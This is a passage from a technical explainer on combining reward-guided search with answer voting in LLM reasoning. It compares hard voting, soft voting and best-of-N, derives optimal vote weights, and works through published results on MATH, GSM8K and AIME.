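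For unfinished prefixes, the tester can run one continuation from each candidate and use its outcome as the label. Each label is a noisy but unbiased estimate of the prefix's chance of success, so the errors average out over many questions. With 64 candidates for each of 200 questions, this takes 12,800 continuations. The average label of the chosen prefixes estimates how often the policy succeeds after the scorer's choice, which is more useful for setting the pool size than whether the chosen prefix is viable.

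An estimate of D/s should compare candidates within each question, so that the scorer's ability to tell easy questions from hard ones doesn't inflate it. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software problems, Iyengar found that a correct candidate outscored a wrong one 79% of the time when the two could come from different problems and 75% of the time when they came from the same problem. If the errors for correct and wrong candidates are normal with the same spread, these figures correspond to D/s values of 1.14 and 0.95.

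Dalal and colleagues also suggest checking the gap between the top two scores, which can be done without an answer key. In one set of 2,770 selections by perplexity, 44% of the gaps were below 0.1, and in one case a wrong path beat the correct one by 0.009. A small gap is a reason to investigate, but it can also mean that the top two candidates are equally good. The gap also tends to shrink as the number of candidates grows.

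A pilot only has to rank the settings correctly. Iyengar used pilots of 32 samples per problem to choose models, sample counts and amounts of checking. In a test on MATH with a simulated checker, the largest error in predicted accuracy averaged 11.1 points, but the chosen setting was only 0.54 points worse than the best one, because most of the error was common to all settings. For methods that return the top-scoring candidate, however, simple curve fitting predicted accuracy at larger sample sizes better than Iyengar's model did, which is another reason to measure accuracy directly at each pool size.

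The last step is to run the whole search on fresh problems with a few promising combinations of pool and width, since the one-step test ignores how each choice affects later ones. The tester can vary the pool and the width separately to see which matters. Dalal and colleagues changed both together. At width 2, with 4 candidates per step, Qwen and Llama already got more than 60% of the gain they got at width 4 with 16 candidates, and Mistral got nearly all of it.

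## Choosing the final answer by vote

Hard voting, soft voting and best-of-N differ in how much they rely on the scorer. The comparisons below use independent samples from the policy, because solutions from a search share steps and contain more similar errors.

### Three rules for the same solutions

Suppose the policy writes N solutions. Solution i ends in answer aᵢ, and the scorer gives it a score pᵢ between 0 and 1. Each rule computes a number for every answer a and returns the answer with the highest one:

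- Hard voting: H(a) = the number of solutions with answer a
- Soft voting: S(a) = the sum of pᵢ over the solutions with answer a
- Best-of-N: B(a) = the largest pᵢ among the solutions with answer a

The three rules can return three different answers from the same six solutions:

| Answer | Scores | Hard voting | Soft voting | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (wrong) | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
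| Y (correct) | 0.8, 0.7 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Z (wrong) | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Hard voting returns X because it ignores the low scores. Best-of-N returns Z because the scorer overrated one solution. Soft voting returns Y, whose scores add up to 1.5. Z has only one solution, which can add at most 1, so Z would lose to Y even with a perfect score. But if two solutions had reached Z with scores of 0.9 each, Z would have won by 1.8 to 1.5. Soft voting is a hedge against isolated scoring errors, but a weaker one when the scorer makes the same error several times.

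All three rules score an answer a by summing pᵢᵗ over the solutions that reach it, but they use different values of t. With t = 0 every solution counts as 1, which is hard voting, and t = 1 gives soft voting. As t grows, the highest score outweighs all the others, which gives best-of-N. In this example Y wins for any t from about 0.3 to just under 4, so the exact choice of t matters little.

### The limit with many samples

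Let q(a) be the probability that the policy reaches answer a, and m(a) the average score of the solutions that reach it. About N × q(a) of the N solutions end in a, and their scores add up to about N × q(a) × m(a). N is the same for every answer, so with enough samples soft voting returns the answer with the largest q(a) × m(a), while hard voting returns the one with the largest q(a).

Suppose the policy reaches one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, with an average score of 0.4, and the correct answer 30% of the time, with an average score of 0.8. The other 20% of solutions are scattered over many answers. Hard voting picks the wrong answer, while soft voting picks the correct one, because 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 is greater than 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. If the correct solutions average only 0.6, their product falls to 0.18 and soft voting also picks the wrong answer, even though correct solutions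 still score higher on average. Because the wrong answer is 5/3 times as frequent, the correct answer wins only if its average score is more than 5/3 times as high, or above about 0.67.

The limit can be a long way off. If every solution scores exactly its answer's average, the correct answer beats the main wrong one about this often:

| Samples | Correct solutions score 0.8 | Correct solutions score 0.6 |
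|---|---|---|
| 20 | 63% | 42% |
| 100 | 78% | 32% |
| 500 | 96% | 15% |

In the second case, every extra sample makes the vote less likely to be right.

In *Inference Scaling Laws*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) proved the corresponding theorems for a set of questions. The accuracy of hard voting converges to the share of questions whose correct answer is the policy's most probable one, and the accuracy of soft voting converges to the share whose correct answer has the largest product of probability and average score. In both cases, the expected accuracy approaches its limit exponentially fast. The proof treats the leading answer's margin over a rival as a sum of N independent terms and bounds the chance that the rival catches up by exp(−Nδ²/2), where δ is the gap between the two answers' probabilities or products. For the gap of 0.04 in the first case above, this bound is still 0.45 after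 1,000 samples.

Wu and colleagues add an informal condition. They expect soft voting to have the higher limit as long as the scorer is "better than random", meaning that it gives correct solutions higher scores on average. This condition is too weak. Suppose a question has three possible answers:

| Answer | Frequency | Average score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.200 |
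| Wrong, convincing | 0.35 | 0.7 | 0.245 |
| Wrong, obvious | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 |

Wrong solutions average 0.45 here, below the 0.5 of correct ones, so the scorer is better than random. But soft voting gets the question wrong, while hard voting gets it right. A safer condition is that, on each question, the correct answer's average score is at least as high as every wrong answer's. Soft voting then succeeds wherever hard voting does, and may succeed on other questions.

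Whether weighting the votes helps depends on how the scorer ranks solutions to the same question, which average calibration does not measure. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared three training methods by weighting each model's votes by the model's own confidence. The weights changed average accuracy by +1.5, +0.4 and −0.8 points relative to unweighted voting. The model that lost accuracy used only a few coarse confidence values, which carried almost no information about which of its attempts was better.

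Best-of-N depends only on the highest scores. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) describes it as a comparison between the upper tails of two score distributions, one for correct solutions and one for incorrect solutions. A scorer that scores correct solutions higher on average can therefore work well for soft voting but fail in best-of-N.

### Best-of-N against soft voting in experiments

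In their 2024 LiteSearch experiments, Wang and colleagues compared the three rules on GSM8K, with 20 solutions per question from Mixtral. Hard voting reached 76.9%, best-of-20 reached 83.3%, and soft voting reached 84.3%. They attribute soft voting's advantage over best-of-20 to the scorer's errors. When a wrong solution gets the highest score, the correct answer can still win the soft vote by appearing more often.

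Soft voting's lead over hard voting is large, at about 98 of the 1,319 test questions. Its lead over best-of-20 is only about 13 questions and was not tested for significance. A sign test would use only the questions that exactly one of soft voting and best-of-20 got right. A net lead of 13 is significant at the 5% level if there are at most about 44 such questions, but the published figures do not include their number.

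Using scores at all helps more consistently. With both Mixtral and Llama3-8B, a soft vote over 5 solutions beat a hard vote over 20 on both GSM8K and TabMWP.

Wu and colleagues also compared the rules on independent samples, using four policies on MATH500 and GSM8K. They scored the samples with a 34-billion-parameter PRM, much larger than three of the policies. Hard voting came last in all eight comparisons. Best-of-N beat soft voting in five and lost in three, but seven of the eight gaps were 0.7 points or less. The exception was Llemma 7B on MATH500, where soft voting scored 43.5% and best-of-N scored 41.7%.

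Which rule does better seems to depend on the scorer. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, tested different PRMs on MATH with 32 solutions per question. These are averages over five policies with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters:

| PRM | Hard voting | Best-of-32 | Soft voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PRM800K-7B | 57.1% | 52.7% | 57.4% |
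| Llama3.1-Mistral-8B | 57.1% | 58.3% | 59.4% |
| Llama3.1-DeepSeek-8B | 57.1% | 58.9% | 59.7% |
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 57.1% | 61.8% | 60.8% |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 59.2% | 65.3% | 63.5% |

Hard voting does not use the PRM, so its higher figure in the last row must come from a difference in the solutions or questions. This makes comparisons within a row safer than comparisons between rows.

With the first PRM, choosing the top-scoring solution lowers accuracy by 4.4 points compared with ignoring the PRM, and soft voting avoids that loss. With the last two, the top-scoring solution is right often enough that soft voting, which also counts the other solutions, lowers accuracy by 1.0 and 1.8 points. Soft voting is never less accurate than hard voting in this table, so it is a reasonable default for an untested scorer. Someone who has a few hundred questions with known answers can measure which rule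 is better.

### The best weights

The raw score is a convenient weight, but not necessarily the best one. Kuang and colleagues derive the best weights from Bayes' rule. Suppose a question has m candidate answers, and the policy reaches the correct one with probability q and each wrong one equally often. Suppose also that the solutions and their scores are independent once the correct answer is fixed.

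If answer a is the correct one, each solution that supports it contributes q × P(score | correct) to the likelihood of the evidence. Each of the other solutions contributes (1 − q) ÷ (m − 1) × P(score | incorrect). Now divide by what the likelihood would be if every solution were incorrect. This quantity is the same for every a, so the division does not affect which answer wins, and it cancels all the solutions that do not support a. Taking logarithms turns the remaining product into a sum of weights:

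wᵢ = log [P(pᵢ | correct) ÷ P(pᵢ | incorrect)] + log [q(m − 1) ÷ (1 − q)]

The first term is the evidence from the score. The second reflects the policy's reliability on the question and is positive if the policy does better than picking one of the m answers at random.

A weight can be negative. In the six-solution example, let q = 0.4 and m = 3, so the second term is 0.29. If a score of 0.2 is four times as common among incorrect solutions as among correct ones, the first term is −1.39 and the weight is −1.10. The three solutions for X then total −3.3, and a fourth would lower the total further. Under plain soft voting, by contrast, every low-scoring solution adds a little support to its answer, and enough of them can outvote a few high-scoring ones.

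If the scores carry no information, the first term is zero and all the weights are equal, which gives hard voting. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studies votes among different models with known accuracies. The optimal weight for each model is the second term of the formula, with that model's accuracy in place of q. On questions with four options, a model that is right 70% of the time gets a weight of log 7, or 1.95, and one that is right 40% of the time gets log 2, or 0.69. Repeated samples from a single model all get the same weight, which again gives hard voting.

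The full formula requires a tester to estimate how scores are distributed among correct and incorrect solutions. Kuang and colleagues found that two simpler rules worked better than such estimates. One weights a solution with score p by p − b, and the other by logit(p) − logit(b), where logit(p) = log(p ÷ (1 − p)). The tester picks the cutoff b using questions with known answers, and under both rules a solution that scores below b counts against its answer.

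Under the first rule, the total for each answer a is S(a) − b × H(a), so with many samples the answer with the largest q(a) × (m(a) − b) wins. In the earlier case, where soft voting chose the wrong answer by 0.20 to 0.18, the correct answer now wins with b = 0.3, because it gets 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and the wrong one gets 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Any b between 0.1 and 0.6 puts the correct answer ahead and keeps its total positive.

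Too high a threshold does harm. With b = 0.7, both totals in that case are negative, at −0.03 and −0.15. A wrong answer that appears in 2% of solutions with an average score of 0.3 totals −0.008 and beats them both because it is rare. In the six-solution example, any b above 0.6 makes the overrated Z win.

On average across 35 combinations of policy and PRM, the logit rule surpassed plain soft voting with 37.1% of the test-time computation on MATH and 21.3% on MATH500. Voting accuracy rises slowly once there are many samples, so a modest gain in accuracy can replace many of them. With 32 solutions on MATH, the logit rule raised average accuracy by 0.2 to 3.2 points over plain soft voting, depending on the PRM. The computation figures exclude the one-time calibration, which used 1,000 questions with 32 solutions each for MATH and 100 questions with 112 solutions each for MATH500.

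The best b differed between policies, even with the same PRM. A chosen b carried over better between subjects. When Kuang and colleagues calibrated a Llama policy on one subject and tested it on ten others, such as law and chemistry, the logit rule averaged 58.2%, compared with 57.6% for plain soft voting. They also calculated results for ideal weights, fitted to each question using its correct answer. These weights gave 61.7% to 68.4% on MATH, 2.5 to 4.1 points above the logit rule. The ideal weights varied widely between questions, and an attempt to predict them for new questions failed.

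### Other ways to combine votes and scores

*Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses the vote as a filter. It discards answers that appear in too few solutions, then returns the highest-scoring solution among the rest. In the six-solution example, dropping answers that appear only once removes Z, and Y wins with a score of 0.8. Di, Ji and colleagues prove that the filter prevents the harm that extra samples can do to best-of-N. The method needs enough samples for the correct answer to pass the filter, so if the policy reaches that answer once in 50 attempts, it needs at least on the order of 50 samples.

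They also prove that soft voting can fail with any number of samples even when every score is exact. Ordinary soft voting fails this way only when wrong answers can earn partial credit, because exact scores would otherwise give every wrong answer a total of zero. For example, suppose a wrong answer has a true score of 0.5 and appears in half the solutions, while the correct answer has a true score of 1 and appears in a fifth. The wrong answer then wins by 0.25 to 0.20.

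*Compare to Correct* (Hua, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the vote by comparing answers in pairs. For any two answers, it pairs every solution that reaches the first with every solution that reaches the second. It then takes the share of pairings in which the first answer's solution scores higher and subtracts the share in which it scores lower. An answer's advantage is the average of these differences over all the other answers, with more weight on the popular ones, and lies between −1 and 1. The method multiplies the answer's vote total by e raised to this advantage, a factor between 0.37 and 2.72.

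With scores from a Qwen PRM, this adjustment raised the average accuracy of a soft vote on mathematics problems from 33.98% to 35.51%. Accuracy rose from 36.4% to 38.6% when the policy was InternLM2-Math-Plus-7B, but only from 39.8% to 40.2% when it was DeepSeekMath 7B.

The adjustment can also weaken the hedge. In the six-solution example, Z's single solution beats every rival in a direct comparison, so Z gets the full factor of 2.72. Y still wins by 3.30 to 2.72 when the adjustment is applied to the hard-vote totals, but Z wins by 2.45 to 1.23 when it is applied to the soft-vote totals. Soft totals already include the scores, so the adjustment counts them twice and gives the overrated solution more influence.

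Weights can also come from the policy's own output, which avoids training a scorer. The evidence for these weights is mixed. Hua and colleagues report an average gain of about 2 points when their adjustment uses the policy's internal confidence. *Frustratingly Easy Majority Voting Using Length Conditioning* (Parascandolo, Sangineto and colleagues, 2026) weights votes by solution length, because longer solutions tend to be wrong more often. It adapts the weights to the test questions without using the answers, and reports consistent improvements over hard voting.

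Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found no such benefit in a larger test. The test combined seven weighting methods, including one based on length, with eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations beat hard voting after correction for multiple comparisons. The weighted vote returned the same answer as the hard vote in 98.5% of cases, so it had little chance to help. Althoubi used only eight solutions per question, compared with 32 to 128 for Hua and colleagues, and moderate weights seldom overturn a lead among so few. The test did not include a separately trained scorer, so the result does not contradict the gains from value models and PRMs.

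One of Althoubi's findings does apply to any weighting scheme. For Qwen3-8B, high confidence in the answer's tokens indicated a correct solution when the model's reasoning mode was off and a wrong one when it was on. A weight that works for one policy can therefore favor wrong answers for another, or for the same policy in a different mode.

### When voting cannot help

A vote can't select a correct answer that none of the sampled solutions reached, so its accuracy can't exceed coverage. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) measured how often that limit matters, using 16 solutions per question from each of three open reasoning models on 150 recent competition problems. The hard vote was right in 78.4% of cases, and the correct answer appeared among the 16 solutions in 87.7%, so perfect weights could have added at most 9.3 percentage points. When the vote was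 wrong, the correct answer was present only 43% of the time (95% confidence interval 32% to 56%).

Even when some solutions reach the correct answer, it may be too rare to win the vote. If a wrong answer appears in 40% of solutions with an average score of 0.3, its frequency times its average score is 0.12. Scores cannot exceed 1, so a correct answer that appears in fewer than 12% of solutions loses a soft vote over many solutions, however highly the scorer rates it. Best-of-N could still return the correct answer, as could a vote that gives low scores negative weights.

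When no solution contains the correct answer, new ones have to be generated by other means. Ma and Zhang replaced the voted answer when at least six of eight additional attempts agreed on a different one. More reasoning from the same model seldom changed anything. When the model wrote programs that a computer ran, the replacements corrected 2.59 errors per 100 cases and introduced none. Help from a second, more accurate model also corrected errors, but using that model alone worked at least as well.

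Shared errors are another limit. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, for a majority vote between a right and a wrong answer, the error rate does not go to zero as voters are added. It goes to the probability of meeting a situation in which a typical voter is wrong more than half the time. With repeated samples from one policy, such a situation is simply a question that the policy tends to get wrong in the same way. The paper also calculates how many independent voters a correlated group is worth:

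n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)γ)

where γ is the correlation between votes. For γ = 0.1, 20 voters are worth about 7 independent ones, and a thousand are worth about 10.

On questions like these, voting is worse than taking a single sample. If the policy reaches the correct answer 30% of the time and one wrong answer 50% of the time, a single sample is right 30% of the time, but a large hard vote is almost never right. If the wrong solutions were spread evenly over seven answers, each would have 10% and the vote would succeed. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that on most of the hard science questions it tested with small models, the samples concentrated on one wrong answer and the vote selected it. Neither the level of agreement nor the model's uncertainty about its tokens reliably warned of this.

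Reasoning models may be more prone to repeating the same wrong answer. Althoubi ran the same Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off and measured how often two wrong answers to the same question matched. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, the rate rose from 38% to 51% with reasoning on, and it rose in all ten comparisons across five benchmarks and two model sizes. But reasoning also cut the share of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were correct, from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. On MATH-500, the two effects roughly cancelled, and voting over eight samples made about a quarter fewer errors than a single sample in either mode.

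When many solutions share an error, a scorer can still correct the vote by giving that error low scores. If it gives the error high scores, every solution containing it carries a high weight, and soft voting fails along with best-of-N. Agreement among the solutions doesn't protect against this failure, because the policy and the scorer are wrong about the same thing.

Finally, voting requires a way to match equivalent answers. Wu and colleagues' theorems treat an answer as a string of text, so "1/2" and "0.5" would count as different answers. If three solutions end in "1/2", two in "0.5" and four in the same wrong answer, the wrong answer wins a hard vote with four votes to three, although five of the nine solutions are correct. Converting answers to a standard form solves this for numbers and most formulas. For programs, a tester can run each one on the same inputs and group those with the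 same outputs.

Proofs have no short final answer to compare. Two correct proofs of the same theorem can use different arguments, and two nearly identical proofs can differ in one step that makes one of them invalid. If every proof counts as its own answer, each gets one vote and hard voting ends in a tie. Soft voting becomes best-of-N, because each proof's total is its own score, so one overrated proof can again decide the result.

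## Combining search with voting, and what it costs

Guided search and voting can be combined in two ways. With a *fallback vote*, the search answers most questions alone, and a vote over fresh samples replaces its answer when that answer has a low score. With a *vote over search results*, the search finishes many solutions to every question, and the vote picks among them. A fallback vote mainly saves tokens, while a vote over search results uses a large token budget to reach higher accuracy.

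### A fallback vote for low-scoring answers

Wang and colleagues added a fallback vote to LiteSearch, with Mixtral as the policy and GSM8K as the test. They discarded every answer that the value model scored below a threshold, then answered those questions with a soft vote over 20 new solutions:

| Method | Accuracy | Thousand tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Search alone | 82.3% | 0.55 |
| Search, with a vote below 0.7 | 84.1% | 0.73 |
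| Search, with a vote below 0.8 | 84.3% | 0.79 |
| Search, with a vote below 0.9 | 84.7% | 0.99 |
| Soft vote over 20 solutions for every question | 84.3% | 2.63 |

With the threshold at 0.8, the combination matches the full soft vote's accuracy with 30% of the tokens. At 0.9, it leads by about five of the 1,319 questions, which is too small a difference to matter. Voting over fewer solutions also saves tokens but lowers accuracy more. A soft vote over five solutions uses 660 tokens and reaches 77.9% accuracy, and one over ten uses 1,320 tokens and reaches 83.0%.

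The token counts show roughly how many questions went to the vote. If a vote on a rejected question costs the average 2,630 tokens, the shares are

(0.73 − 0.55) ÷ 2.63 = 7%, (0.79 − 0.55) ÷ 2.63 = 9%, (0.99 − 0.55) ÷ 2.63 = 17%

or about 90, 120 and 220 questions. The net gains over search alone are about 24, 26 and 32 correct answers. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the lowest-scoring answers. Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 sends about 130 more questions to the vote and gains only eight more correct answers. The true shares may be a little lower, because rejected questions are probably harder and may need longer solutions.

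LiteSearch accepts any finished solution that scores above 0.8, so with a fallback threshold of 0.8, voting is used only on questions where the search found no acceptable solution. A threshold of 0.9 also replaces some answers that the search had accepted. The fallback can correct a misranking, as in the house-flipping question. If the search returns the $65,000 solution, its score of 0.35 is below all three thresholds, so the question goes to a vote. The 20 new solutions start from the question alone and do not build on the misranked first step, and their soft vote gave the right answer on this question.

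Much of the saving comes from easy questions, on which LiteSearch generates about as many tokens as a single greedy solution. It uses more tokens on harder questions, and the fallback adds the tokens needed for a vote mostly where the search has already gone poorly.

### Wrong answers with high scores

The fallback to voting cannot catch a wrong answer that the value model scores highly. If a wrong solution scores 0.95, the search stops, the answer passes every threshold, and no vote takes place.

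The published figures imply that the value model fairly often gave a wrong final answer a score of 0.8 or higher. At that threshold, 15.7% of the final answers were wrong, and an estimated 9% of the questions went to the vote. At least 6.6% of the questions, or about 87, therefore ended with such an answer, even if the vote got all of its questions wrong. If fewer questions went to the vote than estimated, this minimum is higher.

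A longer search, like a larger pool of candidates, has more chances to find a wrong answer with a high score. If 3% of the wrong solutions to a question score above 0.8, ten independent wrong solutions have a 26% chance of including at least one that does. A tester can estimate how often this causes errors by running the vote on a random sample of accepted answers and checking how often it corrects them.

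A fallback is also less useful when the search is already more accurate than the vote. On TabMWP, with Mixtral as the policy, LiteSearch with incremental expansion reached 86.3% at 220 tokens per question, while the soft vote over 20 solutions reached 84.7% at 1,460 tokens. With Llama3-8B as the policy, the vote was more accurate, at 79.6% compared with 77.9% for the search. Wang and colleagues report the fallback only for GSM8K with Mixtral. It might still help on TabMWP, because the vote only has to be more accurate than the search on the rejected questions, not overall.

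### A soft vote over search results

Value-guided search uses a final vote on every question. Wang and colleagues sample blocks of 4,096 tokens, keep the higher-scoring half of the partial solutions, and generate two continuations of each. A budget of 256 generations leaves 128 finished solutions for the final soft vote and uses roughly as many tokens as 256 independent solutions.

They tested it on the 120 problems of AIME and HMMT from 2024 and 2025, with a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model as the policy. A hard vote over 256 solutions averaged 39.7%. The other results at the same budget depend on the scorer:

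| Scorer | Soft vote without search | Search, then soft vote |
|---|---|---|
| Their value model, 1.5B | 43.2% | 45.7% |
| Their reward model trained on pairs of solutions, 1.5B | 40.6% | 42.3% |
| Math-Shepherd PRM, 7B | 41.2% | 41.6% |
| Qwen PRM, 7B | 39.8% | 40.2% |

With the value model, combining search with weighted voting beats the hard vote by 6.0 points. Weighting the votes adds 3.5 points, and search adds the other 2.5, or three problems out of 120. (The paper's abstract gives the budget for the 45.7% result as 64 generations, but its results table gives 256.) The older PRMs hardly improve on the hard vote, with or without search. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because long reasoning traces differ too much from the solutions those PRMs were trained on.

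Search helped only when a soft vote chose the answer. When the highest-scoring solution was selected instead, search had no such advantage over best-of-N. One plausible reason is that search raises the share of good solutions. A vote benefits from every extra good solution, but best-of-N needs only one with a high score, and 256 independent samples often contain one already.

To test whether the value model was guiding the search, Wang and colleagues chose which partial solutions survived at random instead, keeping the blocks, trees and final soft vote the same. Random selection did worse at every budget, and a mixture of random and guided trees performed roughly in between. The value model's block scores therefore helped beyond their use as voting weights.

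Some of that help may come from finishing within the token limit. The policy had a limit of 16,384 tokens, and up to half of its ordinary solutions hit it, often without giving an answer. The value model learned to count unfinished solutions as failures, so a search that follows its scores avoids long approaches. Solutions averaged 11,219 tokens with the search and 12,793 without it. With a higher limit, this part of the gain might shrink.

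Wang and colleagues used AIME 2024 to choose the value model's checkpoint and to compare block sizes and widths. The other three contests are therefore a fairer test, and search beat the soft vote on them by 1.6, 2.3 and 3.9 points.

The same value model also guided larger policies, with mixed results. With a 7-billion-parameter policy and 128 generations, search averaged 56.4% and a hard vote averaged 50.5%. With a 14-billion-parameter policy and 64 generations, search averaged 61.0% and the hard vote 59.6%, but on AIME 2025 search scored 59.6% and the hard vote 67.0%. That loss is only about two problems out of 30, but it fits a known weakness of the value model, which learned from completions by the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Without a soft vote for comparison, it is unclear whether the search discarded good solutions or the voting weights favoured bad ones.

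*KARL* (2026) reports the same pattern outside mathematics, for an agent that answers factual questions by searching through documents. It ran several search trees in parallel, each branching two ways, and pooled their answers. Soft voting beat hard voting, and taking the highest-scoring answer did worse. The search also found more of the relevant documents, although the value model was never trained to predict that.

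*Why Deterministic PRM Guidance Underperforms in Discrete Diffusion Reasoning* (2026) reports contrary results for a diffusion language model, which fills in masked text instead of writing strictly from left to right. On GSM8K with a budget of 32, choosing the highest-scoring finished solution reached 82.7% accuracy, and a soft vote came within 0.4 points of that. PRM-guided search with the same compute trailed by 12.7 points, up from 10.0 points at a budget of eight. Partially masked solutions may be harder to score than ordinary prefixes, so the result may not carry over to other language models.

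### Sharing the budget instead of cutting off

REBASE, short for reward balanced search, gives each prefix a number of continuations that depends on its score. Wu and colleagues designed it to feed a vote. If the budget at one depth is B continuations, prefix j with score Rⱼ gets

Wⱼ = round( B × exp(Rⱼ ÷ T) ÷ Σ exp(Rₖ ÷ T) )

where the sum runs over all prefixes at that depth. The temperature T controls how evenly the search spreads its budget, and the published code uses 0.2. Each finished solution reduces the budget for the next depth by one, so a search with a budget of N ends with about N solutions.

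In the house-flipping example, the cost prefix scores 0.62 and the increase prefix scores 0.33. With a budget of 16, the rule gives them 13 and 3 continuations, while a greedy search would give the increase prefix none. But rounding can still eliminate a prefix. If the 16 first steps were eight copies of each, every copy of the increase prefix would get 0.38 continuations, which rounds to zero, so the search would drop all eight.

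On MATH500, REBASE with a soft vote beat a soft vote over many more independent samples. Compute here is in units of 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations per question:

| Policy | Independent samples | REBASE |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 256 solutions, 8.7 units: 42.8% | 32 solutions, 1.4 units: 45.0% |
| Llemma 7B | 256 solutions, 10.0 units: 45.5% | 32 solutions, 1.5 units: 46.8% |
| Llemma 34B | 64 solutions, 12.1 units: 46.7% | 32 solutions, 7.1 units: 49.2% |

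REBASE's advantage over independent sampling came from the harder problems. On the two easiest levels of MATH, the two methods did about equally well. Monte Carlo tree search did worse than independent sampling at every budget. It left many solutions unfinished, so it used a lot of computation for few votes.

These compute figures appear to leave out the 34-billion-parameter PRM. An independent sample takes about 0.039 units of compute with Llemma 7B and 0.189 with Llemma 34B, a ratio of 7 to 34, which matches the sizes of the policies alone. Including the PRM would not change the comparison within each row much, because the soft vote also uses it to score every solution. But including it would weaken the paper's claim that the small policy with REBASE uses less compute than the large one with a hard vote, which needs no scorer.

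Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, used REBASE with a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on AIME 2024. Accuracy rose faster with REBASE than with independent samples as the solutions got longer, using 16 solutions per question and a hard vote at the end. The token counts exclude the reward model's tokens, and AIME 2024 has only 30 problems.

### Why votes from one tree count for less

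Solutions from the same tree share early steps, so they tend to succeed or fail together. By the earlier formula for correlated voters, n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r), 16 votes with a pairwise correlation r of 0.3 count as only about 2.9 independent votes, and 32 count as about 3.1.

The correlation depends on how much the shared steps matter. Let p be the value of the question and V the value of a prefix that two solutions share. Once the prefix is fixed, each solution succeeds independently with probability V, so both succeed with probability V². Averaging over the prefixes that the policy might write gives

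r = (average of V² − p²) ÷ (p(1 − p))

The numerator is the variance of V. If V is 0.9 or 0.3 with equal probability after the first step, then p is 0.6 and r is 0.09 ÷ 0.24, or 0.375. Sixteen solutions that share this step count as 2.4 independent votes. If the shared step only restates the question, V always equals p, r is zero, and the sixteen solutions still count as sixteen independent votes.

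Question difficulty creates another kind of correlation across a test set, even among samples drawn independently, because most samples are right on easy questions and most are wrong on hard ones. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning*, using GSM8K and three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. By the same formula, 32 samples were equivalent to only 1.7 to 2.1 independent ones. For the Qwen model, single samples were right 79% of the time and a vote over 32 was right 81.9% of the time. The vote would have been right almost every time if correctness were independent across samples. These figures don't measure the further correlation that a tree's shared steps add within each question, because the samples shared no steps.

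Using different prompts lowers the correlation between votes a little. Yu and colleagues gave the same model eight differently structured prompts, such as one for algebra and one for estimation. Across 60 combinations of model and benchmark, the average correlation fell by 16%, but this raised the effective number of independent votes among the eight by only about 0.3, and the changes in accuracy were small and mixed.

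In a search followed by a soft vote, the scorer influences the result twice, first by choosing which branches grow and then by weighting their answers. Suppose 50% of independent solutions are correct and score 0.5 on average, while 30% share a mistake and score 0.8. The correct answer wins a soft vote, 0.25 to 0.24. If a search first selects prefixes in proportion to the same scores, the shares of the two answers become proportional to 0.25 and 0.24. The soft vote then weights them again, giving 0.125 and 0.192, so the mistake wins. A hard vote after the search would avoid the second weighting and return the correct answer.

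Agreement among search results is weak evidence that the scorer was right, since the scorer helped to produce the agreement. But a hard vote is not better in general. In the KARL experiments the soft vote won even after a guided search, so the scores were useful enough to use in both the search and the vote.

### Running several separate trees

A simple way to reduce the dependence is to split the budget among several searches that all start from the question. One search may commit to a poor first step while another avoids it.

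The benefit depends on whether the scorer makes the same error in every tree. Suppose a first step has a value of 0.9 or 0.3 with equal probability, and the scorer picks the better of the two kinds 70% of the time. A hard vote settles each question, and all wrong solutions reach the same wrong answer. With 15 finished solutions, the vote is right this often:

| How the 15 solutions arise | Scoring errors independent between trees | Same error in every tree |
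|---|---|---|
| Independent samples, no scorer | 79% | 79% |
| One tree, one shared first step | 71% | 71% |
| Three trees with five solutions each | 87% | 71% |
| Fifteen trees with one solution each | 97% | 71% |

A single tree does worse here than sampling without a scorer, even though the scorer is right more often than not. The scorer would need to pick the better step about 78% of the time for the tree to match the independent samples. Using separate trees with the same scorer gives a large advantage if its errors are independent across trees, but no advantage if it repeats them in every tree. Real cases fall in between, because each tree samples differently worded steps but the scorer misjudges the same kinds of steps in all of them.

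Wang and colleagues found that in value-guided search, separate trees helped most at large budgets and never did worse than a single tree. Earlier work had found that separate trees could hurt at small budgets. Wang and colleagues think the results differ because they pooled the trees by soft vote, while the earlier work returned the highest-scoring solution. In a soft vote, a weak tree can add a few losing votes without deciding the result.

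### Long reasoning models in 2026

*Thought-Level Beam Search for Reasoning* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) also combines beam search with a soft vote, for long reasoning traces. Its method, Gambit, grows up to 256 solutions in parallel. At regular intervals, the search deletes the 16 with the lowest average scores and replaces them with new branches from the 16 best. The scorer is a small network that takes the policy's internal state as input, so it needs no second language model.

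A solution can gain a new branch only after it has at least 12,000 tokens of its own, because early scores are too noisy. That is close to the length of a full solution in the value-guided search experiments.

Yang and colleagues compared Gambit with a hard vote over 256 independent solutions, and with STEP, a method that uses the same scorer to delete weak solutions but does not replace them. These are averages over AIME 2025 and 2026, HMMT 2024 and 2025, and GPQA Diamond, with tokens in millions per question:

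| Policy | Hard vote | STEP | Gambit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 71.5%, 5.7 | 73.9%, 3.5 | 76.2%, 3.0 |
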